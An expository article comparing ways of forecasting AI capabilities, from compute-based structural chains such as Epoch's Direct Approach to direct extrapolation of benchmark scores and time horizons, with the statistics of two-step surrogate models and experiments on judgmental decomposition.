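# Forecasting AI capabilities through training compute or directly from capability measures

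## The two ways of forecasting and the measures they use

AI capability forecasting estimates what AI systems will be able to do at a future date, or when they will first be able to do a particular task. Forecasters use two main methods. A structural chain models a series of causes, in which spending buys computing power, computing power is used to train models, and better-trained models score higher on tests. A direct extrapolation fits a curve to the test results and extends it. Economists face the same choice, and they call the second kind of model, which fits observed patterns without representing their causes, a reduced-form model.

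A forecaster might want to predict how well the best AI agents will do on a given test of software work two years from now. An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line and a file editor, to work through a task in many steps. One way to make the forecast is to project how much computing power developers will have by then and estimate what a model trained with it could do. Another is to plot the best scores so far by date and extend the trend.

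### The measures

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that developers use to train a model. In 2023 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the largest training run up to then had used around 10²⁵ FLOP. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers checked, reports that training compute for leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010.

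Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss on a word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word before seeing it. If the probability was one half, the loss is 0.69, and if it was one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as developers add resources. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, use one that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in 2022:

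L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training text, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the formula also connects loss to compute. With the exponent α at 0.34, multiplying the number of parameters by ten reduces the second term by more than half.

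A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right. It depends on the tools and other software around the model as well as on the model itself. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a few simple tools and got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The same model reached 62.2% with the best public set-up.

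Scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve to them, most often the logistic curve σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The score climbs from 50% to 73% as x goes from 0 to 1, but only from 95% to 98% as x goes from 3 to 4. Near 0% or 100%, models of quite different ability get almost the same score, so it is hard to tell from the benchmark which of them is better.

The time horizon expresses an AI agent's capability as a length of task instead of a percentage score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa and colleagues timed human experts on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and ran AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve of success against the human time, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5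 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. That figure describes the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and agents usually finish the ones they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate applies across tasks of that length, not to each one. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

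Time horizons have no upper limit, but METR warns that its current set of tasks gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### A structural chain: the Direct Approach

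In 2023, Epoch AI published an interactive model that is a compact example of a structural chain rather than a direct extrapolation, although Epoch calls the underlying framework the Direct Approach. The model estimates when developers will have enough compute to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution if widely deployed.

Epoch estimated that the largest training run of 2023 would cost $61 million and assumed that spending would grow from there, up to a limit set as a share of gross world product. The speed, price and working life of leading chips determine how many operations a dollar buys, which was about 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2023. Multiplying spending by operations per dollar gives about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for that year, which agrees with the size of the largest runs at the time.

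Algorithmic progress is included as a multiplier, because better methods reach the same performance with less compute. Epoch started from an estimate for computer vision of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of about 2.5, and adjusted it by a guess at how much of the progress in that field applies to the models in question. The product of all three is effective compute, which puts models from different years on one scale.

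The compute requirement is estimated from a model's loss. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that if an expert judge cannot tell a model's writing from a human professional's, the model is at least as competent as the professional. The gap between the model's loss and the floor E measures how much evidence each token (a word or piece of a word) gives an ideal judge that a machine wrote the text. Halving the gap doubles the amount of text the judge needs. By their formula, a gap of 0.01 per token lets an ideal judge reach 90% confidence after about 176 tokens. Epoch's median guess is that a human judge needs 53 times as much text, or about 9,300 tokens, which is somewhat more than a typical scientific paper. The scaling law then gives the compute needed to make the gap small enough that the judge cannot tell the two apart. The result is an upper bound because some other way of automating the work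 may take less compute than imitating people, and Epoch lowered its estimates to allow for that.

Epoch draws a value for every uncertain quantity and projects effective compute from those values. It repeats this many times and counts the runs in which effective compute passes the requirement by a given year. With the published default inputs, the chance of passing it was 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029. Epoch presented these figures as the output of one extrapolative model, separate from its authors' overall views.

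Some links in the model have better evidence than others. Spending, chip prices and scaling laws are based on measurements, whereas the human slowdown and the length of text that counts as transformative came from a poll of Epoch's own staff. Epoch also rightly calls the whole model "fundamentally extrapolative", since it projects trends in spending, hardware and algorithms. The model is causal only in how it combines those trends, and does not include the causes of the trends themselves.

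To answer the question about agents, a forecaster could keep the links that lead to effective compute and replace the requirement with a curve that predicts the test score from compute or loss.

### Fitting the capability measure itself

The simplest alternative is to plot the best score at each date and fit a logistic curve. Suppose the best agent solved 20% of the tasks a year ago and solves 50% today. A logistic curve through those two points predicts 94% two years from now, while a straight line would predict an impossible 110%.

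Time horizons have no such ceiling, so forecasters project their doubling forward. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one such forecast from January 2026. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median guess to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

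Even this simple method requires choosing how much of the past to fit. METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole series and about 131 days from 2023 on. Two years of growth from five hours gives roughly 66 hours at the slower rate and 240 hours at the faster one.

Another option is to fit a latent capability factor first, a general score inferred from results on many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and chose the values that best reproduce the scores through

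score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fit uses neither compute nor release date. The researchers later plotted the best models' capability against release date and found that it rose in a nearly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year.

That line can forecast the score on a single benchmark once the benchmark's difficulty and slope are known. On an imaginary benchmark with a slope of 2, where today's best model scores 50%, two more years would add 1.1 units and raise the expected best score to 90%. On a benchmark one unit harder, the same gain would raise the best score from 12% to 55%. A curve fitted to the harder benchmark alone would give a less reliable forecast, because nearly all the data so far would lie on the flat part at the bottom. The method assumes that a single number describes a model, and Ho and colleagues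 found exceptions: Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

Epoch AI now maintains a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Globaia's chart of the index, the best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That is about 14 points a year, and at that pace the best score would reach about 202 in late 2028.

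### Two separate choices

A forecaster decides whether to start from compute or from the date, and whether to predict the score directly or through an intermediate variable. Any combination of these choices is possible, so forecasting methods don't divide simply into compute and trends. Sarma and colleagues, for instance, treat compute-centric models and trend extrapolation as separate methods, yet they list the growth of training compute and scaling laws under trend extrapolation.

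| Input | One-step fit | Two-step fit |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Compute → score. Pimpale and colleagues fit a logistic curve of benchmark score against the logarithm of training FLOP. | Compute → loss → score. A developer trains small models, fits loss against compute, then fits accuracy against loss. Barnett and Besiroglu go from loss to the length of text that passes as human. |
| Date | Date → score. Cotra extends the time horizon by its past doubling time. | Date → general capability → score. Ho and colleagues extend the capability trend, and a benchmark's logistic curve turns the result into a score. |

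Both one-step fits are direct extrapolations, including the one that uses compute. The fit from compute through loss to score is a structural chain. The fit from date through general capability to score also has an intermediate variable, but the date does not cause capability, since the passing of time does not train models. So if two-step fits from the date beat one-step fits from the date, that is evidence for using an intermediate variable, but not for using compute.

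Pimpale and colleagues give several reasons for using an intermediate variable, a measure of general capability that links release date to benchmark score. A general capability may exist and drive many scores at once, a common scale may smooth out differences between individual models, and each half of the fit can use different data. Only a few models are at the frontier at any date, but every model with both a capability score and a benchmark result helps to fit the curve between them. In early 2025, they used this method to forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified. They predicted a rating based on users' votes between pairs of answers from the release date, then predicted the benchmark score from that rating. Their forecast for January 2026 was 87% for agents with well-tuned tools and 54% for agents with simple tools. Observational scaling laws, which predict a model's result on one benchmark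 from its results on others, also assume a shared capability.

The choice of input depended mostly on what data was available. Developers no longer disclose training compute for most leading models, but release dates are public. Pimpale and colleagues treat the release date as a rough proxy for compute and algorithmic progress combined, which works as long as both keep advancing at their usual pace.

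### Three tests of a method

The simplest test of a forecasting method is its accuracy while the existing trend continues. In a backtest, the forecaster measures this by fitting the method to earlier data only and scoring it on later results that are already known. While the trend continues, a direct extrapolation doesn't need to explain what causes it, but a forecast through training compute can lose accuracy from an error in any of its steps.

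Forecasting accurately is harder when the trend changes. Ho and colleagues showed that a straight line fitted to capability scores in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated scores over the following year, probably because developers then turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A forecast that works through training compute does better only if one of its steps captures the change. Epoch's model includes training compute but not the compute an AI system uses while it answers, so its user would have had to recognise the new method and count it as algorithmic progress.

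The third test is whether forecasters can use a method to answer "what if" questions. Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around these questions because officials need to know how a change in investment or policy would alter the outcome. If spending on training stopped growing next year, a user of Epoch's chain would set spending growth to zero and rerun the model, and a user of a fit of score against compute would enter a lower compute value. A fit against the date has no input for this change, with or without an intermediate variable.

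The *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) describes the framework's output as a conditional forecast, which holds only if scaling laws continue and the other assumptions are right. One of those assumptions, built into the interactive model's equations, is that algorithmic progress depends only on the date. In the example of frozen spending, algorithmic progress therefore continues at full speed after budgets stop growing. If researchers need growing budgets to find and test better algorithms, the model will predict transformative AI too early.

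## Statistical theory: when an extra step adds error and when it removes it

A forecast that goes from compute to loss to score contains two errors, one from predicting the loss and another from predicting the score from it. This compounding of errors is a common objection to structural chains, but it doesn't imply that a direct extrapolation would be more accurate, because a direct extrapolation contains both errors too.

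### How errors pass through two steps

Let C be the input, such as the logarithm of training compute, x the intermediate variable and y the outcome. A two-step fit assumes that

x = f(C) + e₁

y = g(x) + e₂

If x is loss and y is a benchmark score, e₁ is the gap between a model's loss and the loss predicted from its compute, and e₂ is the gap between its score and the score predicted from its loss.

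Suppose for now that the forecaster knows the curves f and g exactly. The forecast for a new model is then g(f(C)). If the model's loss turns out higher than predicted by e₁, its score moves by about g′ × e₁, where g′ is the slope of g at the predicted loss. The forecast therefore misses by about g′e₁ + e₂, and the variance of the outcome around the forecast is

Var(y) ≈ g′² × Var(e₁) + Var(e₂) + 2g′ × Cov(e₁, e₂)

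The covariance in the last term measures whether the two errors tend to go together, and it is zero if they are unrelated. Scores fall as loss rises, so g′ is negative. If models with unexpectedly high loss also tend to score worse than their loss predicts, the covariance is also negative, so the last term is positive and the errors reinforce each other. If those models tend to score better than their loss predicts, the errors partly cancel.

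Suppose that a 0.01 change in loss changes the score by 0.8 points, and that the errors in the two steps are uncorrelated. If the error in the loss forecast has a standard deviation of 0.02, it contributes 1.6 points to the error in the score. If the step from loss to score has an error of 1.2 points, the whole forecast has a standard deviation of √(1.6² + 1.2²) = 2.0 points, less than the 2.8 points given by adding the two standard deviations.

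Suppose the forecaster ignores loss and fits the score directly against compute. Substituting the equation for x into the equation for y gives y ≈ g(f(C)) + g′e₁ + e₂. The scores scatter around this direct curve with the same standard deviation of 2.0 points, because models with equal compute differ in loss whether or not the forecaster measures it. *Clinical trials with mechanism evaluation of intervention(s)* makes the same substitution for medical trials. In its simulations, direct estimates of a treatment's effect were right on average but became less precise as the intermediate variable's influence on the outcome grew.

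In practice no forecaster knows the curves exactly, and the accuracy of the two methods differs mainly in how well each one estimates them.

### A worked example

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, published curves for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Their intermediate variable is task loss, which they compute on the text of the correct answers:

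L = 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24 + 0.45

Accuracy = 1 − 0.74/(1 + exp(−4.83 × (L − 0.62)))

The accuracy curve rises towards 100% as the loss falls. At high loss it levels off at 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

For a model with 6.89 billion parameters (N) and 3.95 trillion training tokens (D), the first two terms of the loss formula are 0.208 and 0.095, so the predicted loss is about 0.753. The second formula then gives an accuracy of about 51.5%. The slope of the curve there is about −0.81, so an error of 0.01 in the loss changes the predicted accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points.

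The model's measured accuracy was about 49%. Much of the gap probably comes from rounding in the published coefficients. An exponent printed as 0.23 could be anywhere from 0.225 to 0.235, and at this model size that range alone moves the predicted accuracy between 53.4% and 49.6%. Bhagia and colleagues used their unrounded coefficients and missed by only 0.6 points. This sensitivity affects other forecasts too, since a forecaster who estimates an exponent from small models will rarely know it to within 0.005.

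The 0.6-point error combines the errors from two steps. The predicted loss was off by 1.3%, or about 0.01, which the slope of the accuracy curve turns into 0.8 points of accuracy. Given the model's true loss, the accuracy curve was off by about 0.15 points. The combined error was smaller than 0.8 points because the two errors partly cancelled.

HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the sensible continuation of a short description, has a steeper accuracy curve than MMLU, with a coefficient of 12.74 compared with 4.83. For the same model, the published formulas give a HellaSwag loss of 0.653 and an accuracy of 85.6%, and an error of 0.01 in loss shifts the predicted accuracy by 1.4 points. In the steepest part of the curve, around 62% accuracy, the same error would shift it by 2.3 points, compared with 0.9 for MMLU.

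A steep curve can still give a good forecast if the loss error is small, because the variance formula multiplies the squared slope by the variance of the loss error. HellaSwag's loss was easier to predict, and Bhagia and colleagues missed it by only 0.3%, or about 0.002, which adds about 0.3 points of error to the accuracy forecast.

A forecaster can also choose an intermediate variable that makes the slope very large. The same researchers tried a loss that also takes the wrong answers into account. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, this loss is 0.69 for a model that guesses and 0.65 for one that gets 83% right. An error of 0.01 in the predicted loss therefore changes the predicted accuracy by about 8 percentage points on average.

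### Why a point forecast is not the average outcome

The HellaSwag forecast of 85.6% comes from putting a single predicted loss into the accuracy curve. Suppose the forecaster instead thinks losses of 0.603 and 0.703 are equally likely. The corresponding accuracies are 91.2% and 77.2%, which average 84.2%. This average is below the point forecast because the curve flattens towards the top, so accuracy rises less at the lower loss than it falls at the higher one.

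For small uncertainties, the general rule is

average of g(x) ≈ g(average of x) + ½ × g″ × Var(x)

where g″ is the curvature of g, negative where the curve bends downwards and positive where it bends upwards. At the point in the MMLU example the curve is almost straight, and the same uncertainty about the loss would change the average by only about 0.15 points.

Direct extrapolations also have this problem when they extend a trend on a logarithmic scale. With METR's two doubling times, a five-hour time horizon grows to about 66 or 240 hours in two years. If a forecaster considers the two rates equally likely, the average of the two outcomes is about 150 hours, while projecting at the average of the two growth rates gives about 125.

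The usual remedy is to average the results of many random draws, like those in Epoch AI's interactive model. Forecasting a median requires less care. If the curve from loss to score only rises or only falls, the score at the median loss is the median score, apart from the error of that last step.

### When the extra step helps

The case of straight lines shows what a forecaster gains by estimating two curves instead of one. Let x = aC + e₁ and y = bx + e₂, with unrelated errors. One unit of C then changes y by a × b. Given n models with known C, x and y, the forecaster can regress y on C directly, or estimate a and b separately and multiply them. In large samples the variances of the two estimates are

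direct: [b² × Var(e₁) + Var(e₂)] / [n × Var(C)]

two-step: [b² × Var(e₁) + R² × Var(e₂)] / [n × Var(C)]

R² is the share of the variation in x that C explains. It lies between 0 and 1, so under these assumptions the two-step estimate is always at least as precise as the direct estimate. Loeys, Moerkerke and Vansteelandt (2015), in *A cautionary note on the power of the test*, credit this result to the statistician D. R. Cox, who showed it in 1960. The two-step estimate can be more precise because the forecaster can use all the variation in x to estimate b, including the part unrelated to C.

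The size of this gain depends on R², the share of the variation in loss that compute explains. If the two error terms in the direct formula are equally large, the two-step estimate has a variance 25% lower when compute explains half of the variation, but only 0.5% lower when it explains 99%. Scaling laws fit very closely within a family of models that one developer trains in the same way, so fitting two steps to the same few models should bring almost no gain. The gain could be larger among models from many developers, whose loss varies more at a given level of compute.

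The gain also depends entirely on the assumption that C affects y only through x. A cautious forecaster might drop the assumption, include C in the regression of y on x, and add its direct effect to a × b. Loeys and colleagues note that in linear models this sum exactly equals the estimate from the direct regression, so the extra step gains nothing. Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, reached a similar conclusion in a much more general setting. Without the assumption, an intermediate variable adds no precision if researchers observe it only where they already have the outcome. It helps when they also have cases where they observe the intermediate variable but not the outcome.

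#### More data for one of the steps

Extra data is often a stronger reason to use two steps. *Modular Regression* (Jin and Rothenhäusler, 2022) gives the example of predicting patients' health two years after an operation. Few patients have complete records. For patients who had their operation recently, doctors know their condition at the time and perhaps after one year. An older data set may contain patients' health after one year and after two, but no measurements from the time of the operation. A direct regression can use only the complete records, while a two-step method can use all three groups.

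Bhagia and colleagues were in a similar position. They had 16 finished training runs for estimating the loss curve, but about 1,400 checkpoints (copies of the models saved during training) for estimating the accuracy curve. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so they contain less information than 1,400 separate models would, but they still cover the accuracy curve far more densely than 16 points could.

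Data on one step cannot make up for a shortage on the other, however. With n₁ models for the step from C to x and n₂ for the step from x to y, the variance is roughly

b² × Var(e₁) / [n₁ × Var(C)] + R² × Var(e₂) / [n₂ × Var(C)]

A very large n₂ removes the second term but leaves the first unchanged, so thousands of benchmark results won't help much if the forecaster has only a handful of models to show how loss depends on compute.

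#### A well-founded curve for each step

The formulas so far assume that the shape of each curve is known. Capability forecasts usually extend beyond the data, where an error in the assumed shape can matter more than scatter in the measurements. If small models all score near chance on a benchmark, a direct fit to their scores gives little indication of where accuracy will start to rise. Their loss may still be falling steadily, and a forecaster can extend that decline with a power law, then convert loss to accuracy using a curve with a floor at chance and a ceiling at 100%. These restrictions make the forecast more precise if they are right, but the forecaster still has to extend the accuracy curve to losses that no small model has reached.

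One machine learning argument for using intermediate variables applies only partly to compute forecasts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) analyses linear models that predict a few human-understandable concepts from many inputs, then predict the outcome from those concepts. These models have lower error than direct models when there are few concepts compared with inputs and the outcome is much noisier than the concepts. A compute forecast has one or two inputs and one intermediate variable, so it cannot benefit from having fewer quantities to estimate, and only the comparison of noise levels is relevant.

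*Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) examines a similar trade-off in forecasting over time. Repeating a one-step forecast compounds its errors, but a long-range forecast is difficult to estimate directly.

### When the extra step hurts

Noise in the measured intermediate variable x widens the scatter and also makes the estimated slope of y on x too flat, because some of the apparent differences in x are only measurement error and have no effect on y. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true x, the estimated slope will be 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of the true one. A two-step forecast then understates the effect of C by a fifth, and adding more models of the same kind does not correct this. A direct fit avoids the problem because it does not use x. Bhagia and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging loss and accuracy over five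 neighbouring checkpoints.

Errors in the shape of the fitted curves can cancel out the gain even when the other assumptions hold. Jin and Rothenhäusler simulated data in which the outcome depended on the input only through the intermediate variables, as the theory requires. When they fitted each step separately with random forests, a flexible machine-learning method, and combined the results without correction, the estimate had much more bias than ordinary regression and about the same spread. A corrected version, built so that errors in the two steps largely offset each other, had negligible bias and a standard deviation more than 40% below that of ordinary regression.

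#### A second route from input to outcome

The most serious problem arises when C also affects y without going through x. For instance, larger training budgets might go together with more practice on tool use, which could raise an agent's score without changing its loss on ordinary text. In the linear case, y = bx + cC + e₂, and the true effect of C is ab + c. A forecaster who regresses y on x alone and multiplies the slope by a gets ab + R²c on average, which leaves out (1 − R²)c of the true effect.

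This bias depends on the same R² as the gain in precision. If compute explains nearly all the variation in loss, then loss is a stand-in for compute, so the fitted curve from loss to score captures most of the second route's effect and the two methods give almost the same answer. The bias matters more when loss varies for many other reasons, or when the forecaster takes the accuracy curve from a different group of models, in which loss and the second route are related differently.

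Medical statisticians have studied this problem for decades because they often rely on surrogate outcomes, early measurements that stand in for a later result, as tumour size does for survival. In 1989 Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate is valid only if, once researchers know its value, also knowing which treatment a patient received does not improve their prediction of the final outcome. In a compute forecast, compute corresponds to the treatment, loss to the surrogate and the benchmark score to the final outcome.

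In *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026) use data from an HIV trial to show that Prentice's condition can fail badly. The outcome was patients' count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, after 96 weeks, and the surrogate was the count after 20 weeks. Without assuming the condition, they estimated that the newer treatments raised the final count by 62.1 cells per cubic millimetre, with a standard error of 9.2. Assuming it cut the standard error to 3.9 but also halved the estimate, to 31.5. The 95% interval around the lower estimate ran from 24 to 39, so a researcher who relied on it would have confidently underestimated the effect.

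Liu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to an effect of the newer treatments that did not act through the week-20 count. Among patients with the same week-20 count and the same background, those on the newer treatments had about 35 more cells at week 96. From this they calculated that the restricted estimate should fall short by 31.2 cells, and the actual shortfall was 30.6.

A forecaster who has compute, loss and scores for the same models can run a similar check by adding compute to the regression of score on loss. If compute still helps to predict the score, it probably affects the score through something other than loss, or else the curve has the wrong shape. The check is weak when compute and loss are closely correlated, because the regression cannot separate their effects.

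#### Hidden common causes and changed conditions

Prentice's condition can fail even if the whole effect passes through the intermediate variable. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how this happens when an unobserved factor influences both the short-term and the long-term outcome. Estimates that ignore this factor can exaggerate the long-term effect or even get its direction wrong, as when a change to a product increases short-term engagement but drives customers away in the long run.

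For AI models, the quality of the training data could be a factor of this kind. Better data might lower the loss and also improve answers in ways the loss doesn't capture. The forecaster would then attribute some of the data's effect to the lower loss, and overestimate the gain from a fall in loss that comes from compute alone. In the variance formula, this appears as a correlation between e₁ and e₂. The correlation changes the scatter around both kinds of forecast, but it biases only the slope from x to y, which a direct fit doesn't use. Direct fits have a similar bias if models trained with more compute also tend to have better data.

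A two-step forecast also requires the relation between the intermediate variable and the outcome to be the same where the forecaster learned it and where they apply it. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, call this comparability and illustrate it with advertising. Clicks may predict purchases well for informative advertisements, but a clickbait advertisement can attract many clicks and sell nothing. They recommend combining several intermediate variables, since a single one is less likely to capture every route to the outcome.

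#### How surrogates have performed

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them from Riverside's short-term outcomes, using the relation between early and later employment at three other sites. With only six quarters of data, their estimate came close to the programme's measured effect on employment over nine years, and its standard errors were 35% smaller than those of the direct estimate.

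*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) reports a broader test on nine randomised trials in developing countries, with outcomes 5 to 20 years after treatment. The surrogate estimates had standard errors about half as large (52%), on average, as those of the direct estimates. However, they underestimated positive effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations of the outcome, and the bias was negative with every estimation method the researchers used. The researchers suspect that missing surrogates and errors in the predictive model caused the bias. They found no sign that it was smaller where the surrogates predicted the outcome more accurately, which suggests that a close fit between loss and score would not by itself show that a chain is sound.

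If compute affects the outcome by more than one route, a two-step forecast is biased. When data are scarce, a small bias can be acceptable if the method halves the standard error. As observations accumulate, the variance of both methods shrinks but the bias remains. The two-step forecast is therefore most useful when there are few direct observations, and a direct fit becomes the better choice as their number grows.

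## Experiments on human estimation: when breaking a question into parts helps

People with no data to fit a curve to can still estimate a quantity by guessing its parts and combining the guesses. Psychologists call this decomposition, and since the 1970s they have tested whether it gives better answers than guessing the whole directly. The term covers three calculations, and a result for one may not hold for another.

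A forecaster can multiply quantities, such as the size of a market and one company's share of it. Epoch AI estimates training compute this way, multiplying spending by operations per dollar.

A forecaster can also multiply probabilities, if an event X will happen only when several steps succeed in turn:

P(X) = P(Y₁) × P(Y₂ given Y₁) × P(Y₃ given Y₁ and Y₂)

Or the forecaster can average over conditions, by judging how likely X is if some other event C happens and how likely it is if C doesn't:

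P(X) = P(C) × P(X given C) + P(not C) × P(X given not C)

### Guessing large quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students at the Wharton School up to five quantities to estimate. About half of the students, chosen at random, guessed each quantity directly. The rest answered smaller questions whose answers combine into an estimate by simple arithmetic. To estimate how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970, for example, they guessed the US population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the number of packs each Polaroid owner used and the share of the film that was colour.

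The researchers scored each answer by the factor by which it missed. If the true value is 10, guesses of 2 and 50 both miss by a factor of 5. Americans used 51 million packs of the film. In the three groups of students, the median direct guess missed by factors of 21, 10 and 5, while the median guess built from parts missed by factors of 2.1, 7.0 and 2.7. Across all questions and groups, guesses built from parts were less accurate than direct guesses in only one of 13 comparisons.

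Breaking a question into parts helped most where the students knew least. Most had a fair idea of how many families lived in the United States, and the median guess missed by a factor of 1.4 or less with either method. For tobacco production, 64% of the direct guesses were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of those built from parts. Neither method gave a usable estimate of how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia high-school students sent in to a contest, which was 66.5 million. The median direct guesses missed by factors of 831 and 351, and the median guesses built from parts by 148 and 185.

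In 1988, MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic made the same comparison with 16 similar quantities, such as the value of imported cars sold in the United States in the previous year. They also found that breaking up the question improved accuracy.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that the benefit of breaking up a question depended on the kind of quantity being estimated. They reasoned that people have little feel for numbers in the tens of millions and tend to guess smaller ones that sound more reasonable. Breaking up the question should help if it replaces such a number with more familiar ones. To check this, they sorted 15 problems from the two earlier studies by the size of the answer and by how much people disagreed or doubted themselves.

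Decomposition reduced the error on all nine problems whose answers were both very large and uncertain. The typical error fell from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3 on the six problems from the 1988 study, and from 18 to 5.7 on the three from 1975. On five problems with smaller and less uncertain answers, such as the number of physicians, the typical error rose from 1.8 to 2.3. On the last problem, the number of high-school dropouts, the error fell from 5.4 to 2.3 even though the answer was fairly small. This comparison may exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because MacGregor and Armstrong left out the five problems from 1988 that fell between the two groups and chose the boundary partly to split the rest evenly.

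They then tried ten new problems on 280 people who had answered a newspaper advertisement, and collected 1,078 estimates. The table gives the average factor by which each method's estimates were off.

| Quantity | True value | Direct guess | Built from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
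| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
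| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Decomposition reduced the error for five of the six large quantities, although only the gains for accidents, wheat and area were statistically significant. MacGregor and Armstrong describe a roughly 20-fold improvement overall, but they calculated that figure by subtracting the error factor with decomposition from the one without it and taking the median. Dividing the two factors instead gives a median improvement of about fourfold, with individual results ranging from 50 times better to 1.4 times worse.

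Breaking the question into parts gave worse estimates for three of the four smaller quantities. In the question about Argentine immigrants, for example, people's guesses for each part varied as much as their direct guesses for the whole, so the parts were no easier to estimate. Errors in the same direction also multiply, so if two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. One part of the Argentine question was the US population, which the median participant misjudged by a factor of about two. *Divide and Conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) avoided that problem by giving participants the population figure.

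Even where decomposition helped, it mostly prevented very large errors and did not make close answers more common. Across all ten problems, 10.9% of the direct guesses and 9.0% of the guesses built from parts came within 10% of the true value. Participants in both conditions expected about a third or more of their answers to be that close.

MacGregor and Armstrong recommend testing a question on about 20 people first. If the answer is likely to have seven or more digits, the forecaster should compare how widely the guesses vary with each method, and guess directly if the direct guesses vary less. Their own data include a case where this rule fails badly. The middle half of the direct guesses for car accidents ran from about 100,000 to 1.5 million, far below the true 24.1 million. When people broke the question into parts, the middle half ran from 1.2 million to 63 million, a range that included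 the right answer but was wider, even on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster following the rule would have guessed directly because those guesses varied less.

In most of these experiments the researchers wrote the parts themselves. Armstrong and colleagues also asked 11 students to break up two problems on their own. These students did somewhat worse than 11 others who received ready-made parts, although the difference could easily be due to chance. In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) found that people can learn to construct useful breakdowns, but that a wrong fact in one part can seriously bias the result.

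### Splitting a time series by its causes

Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum (2005), in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, applied the idea to trends whose causes push in opposite directions. The number of road accidents, for instance, equals the miles people drive times the accidents per mile. More driving raises the total, and safer cars and roads lower it. A forecaster can extrapolate the two parts separately and multiply the results.

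Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum expected breaking a series into parts to help when the future of the series is highly uncertain, the forecaster knows enough about the subject to identify a different force behind each part, the forces imply trends in different directions, and each part is easier to forecast accurately than the whole. A forecaster can check the last condition by backtesting each part.

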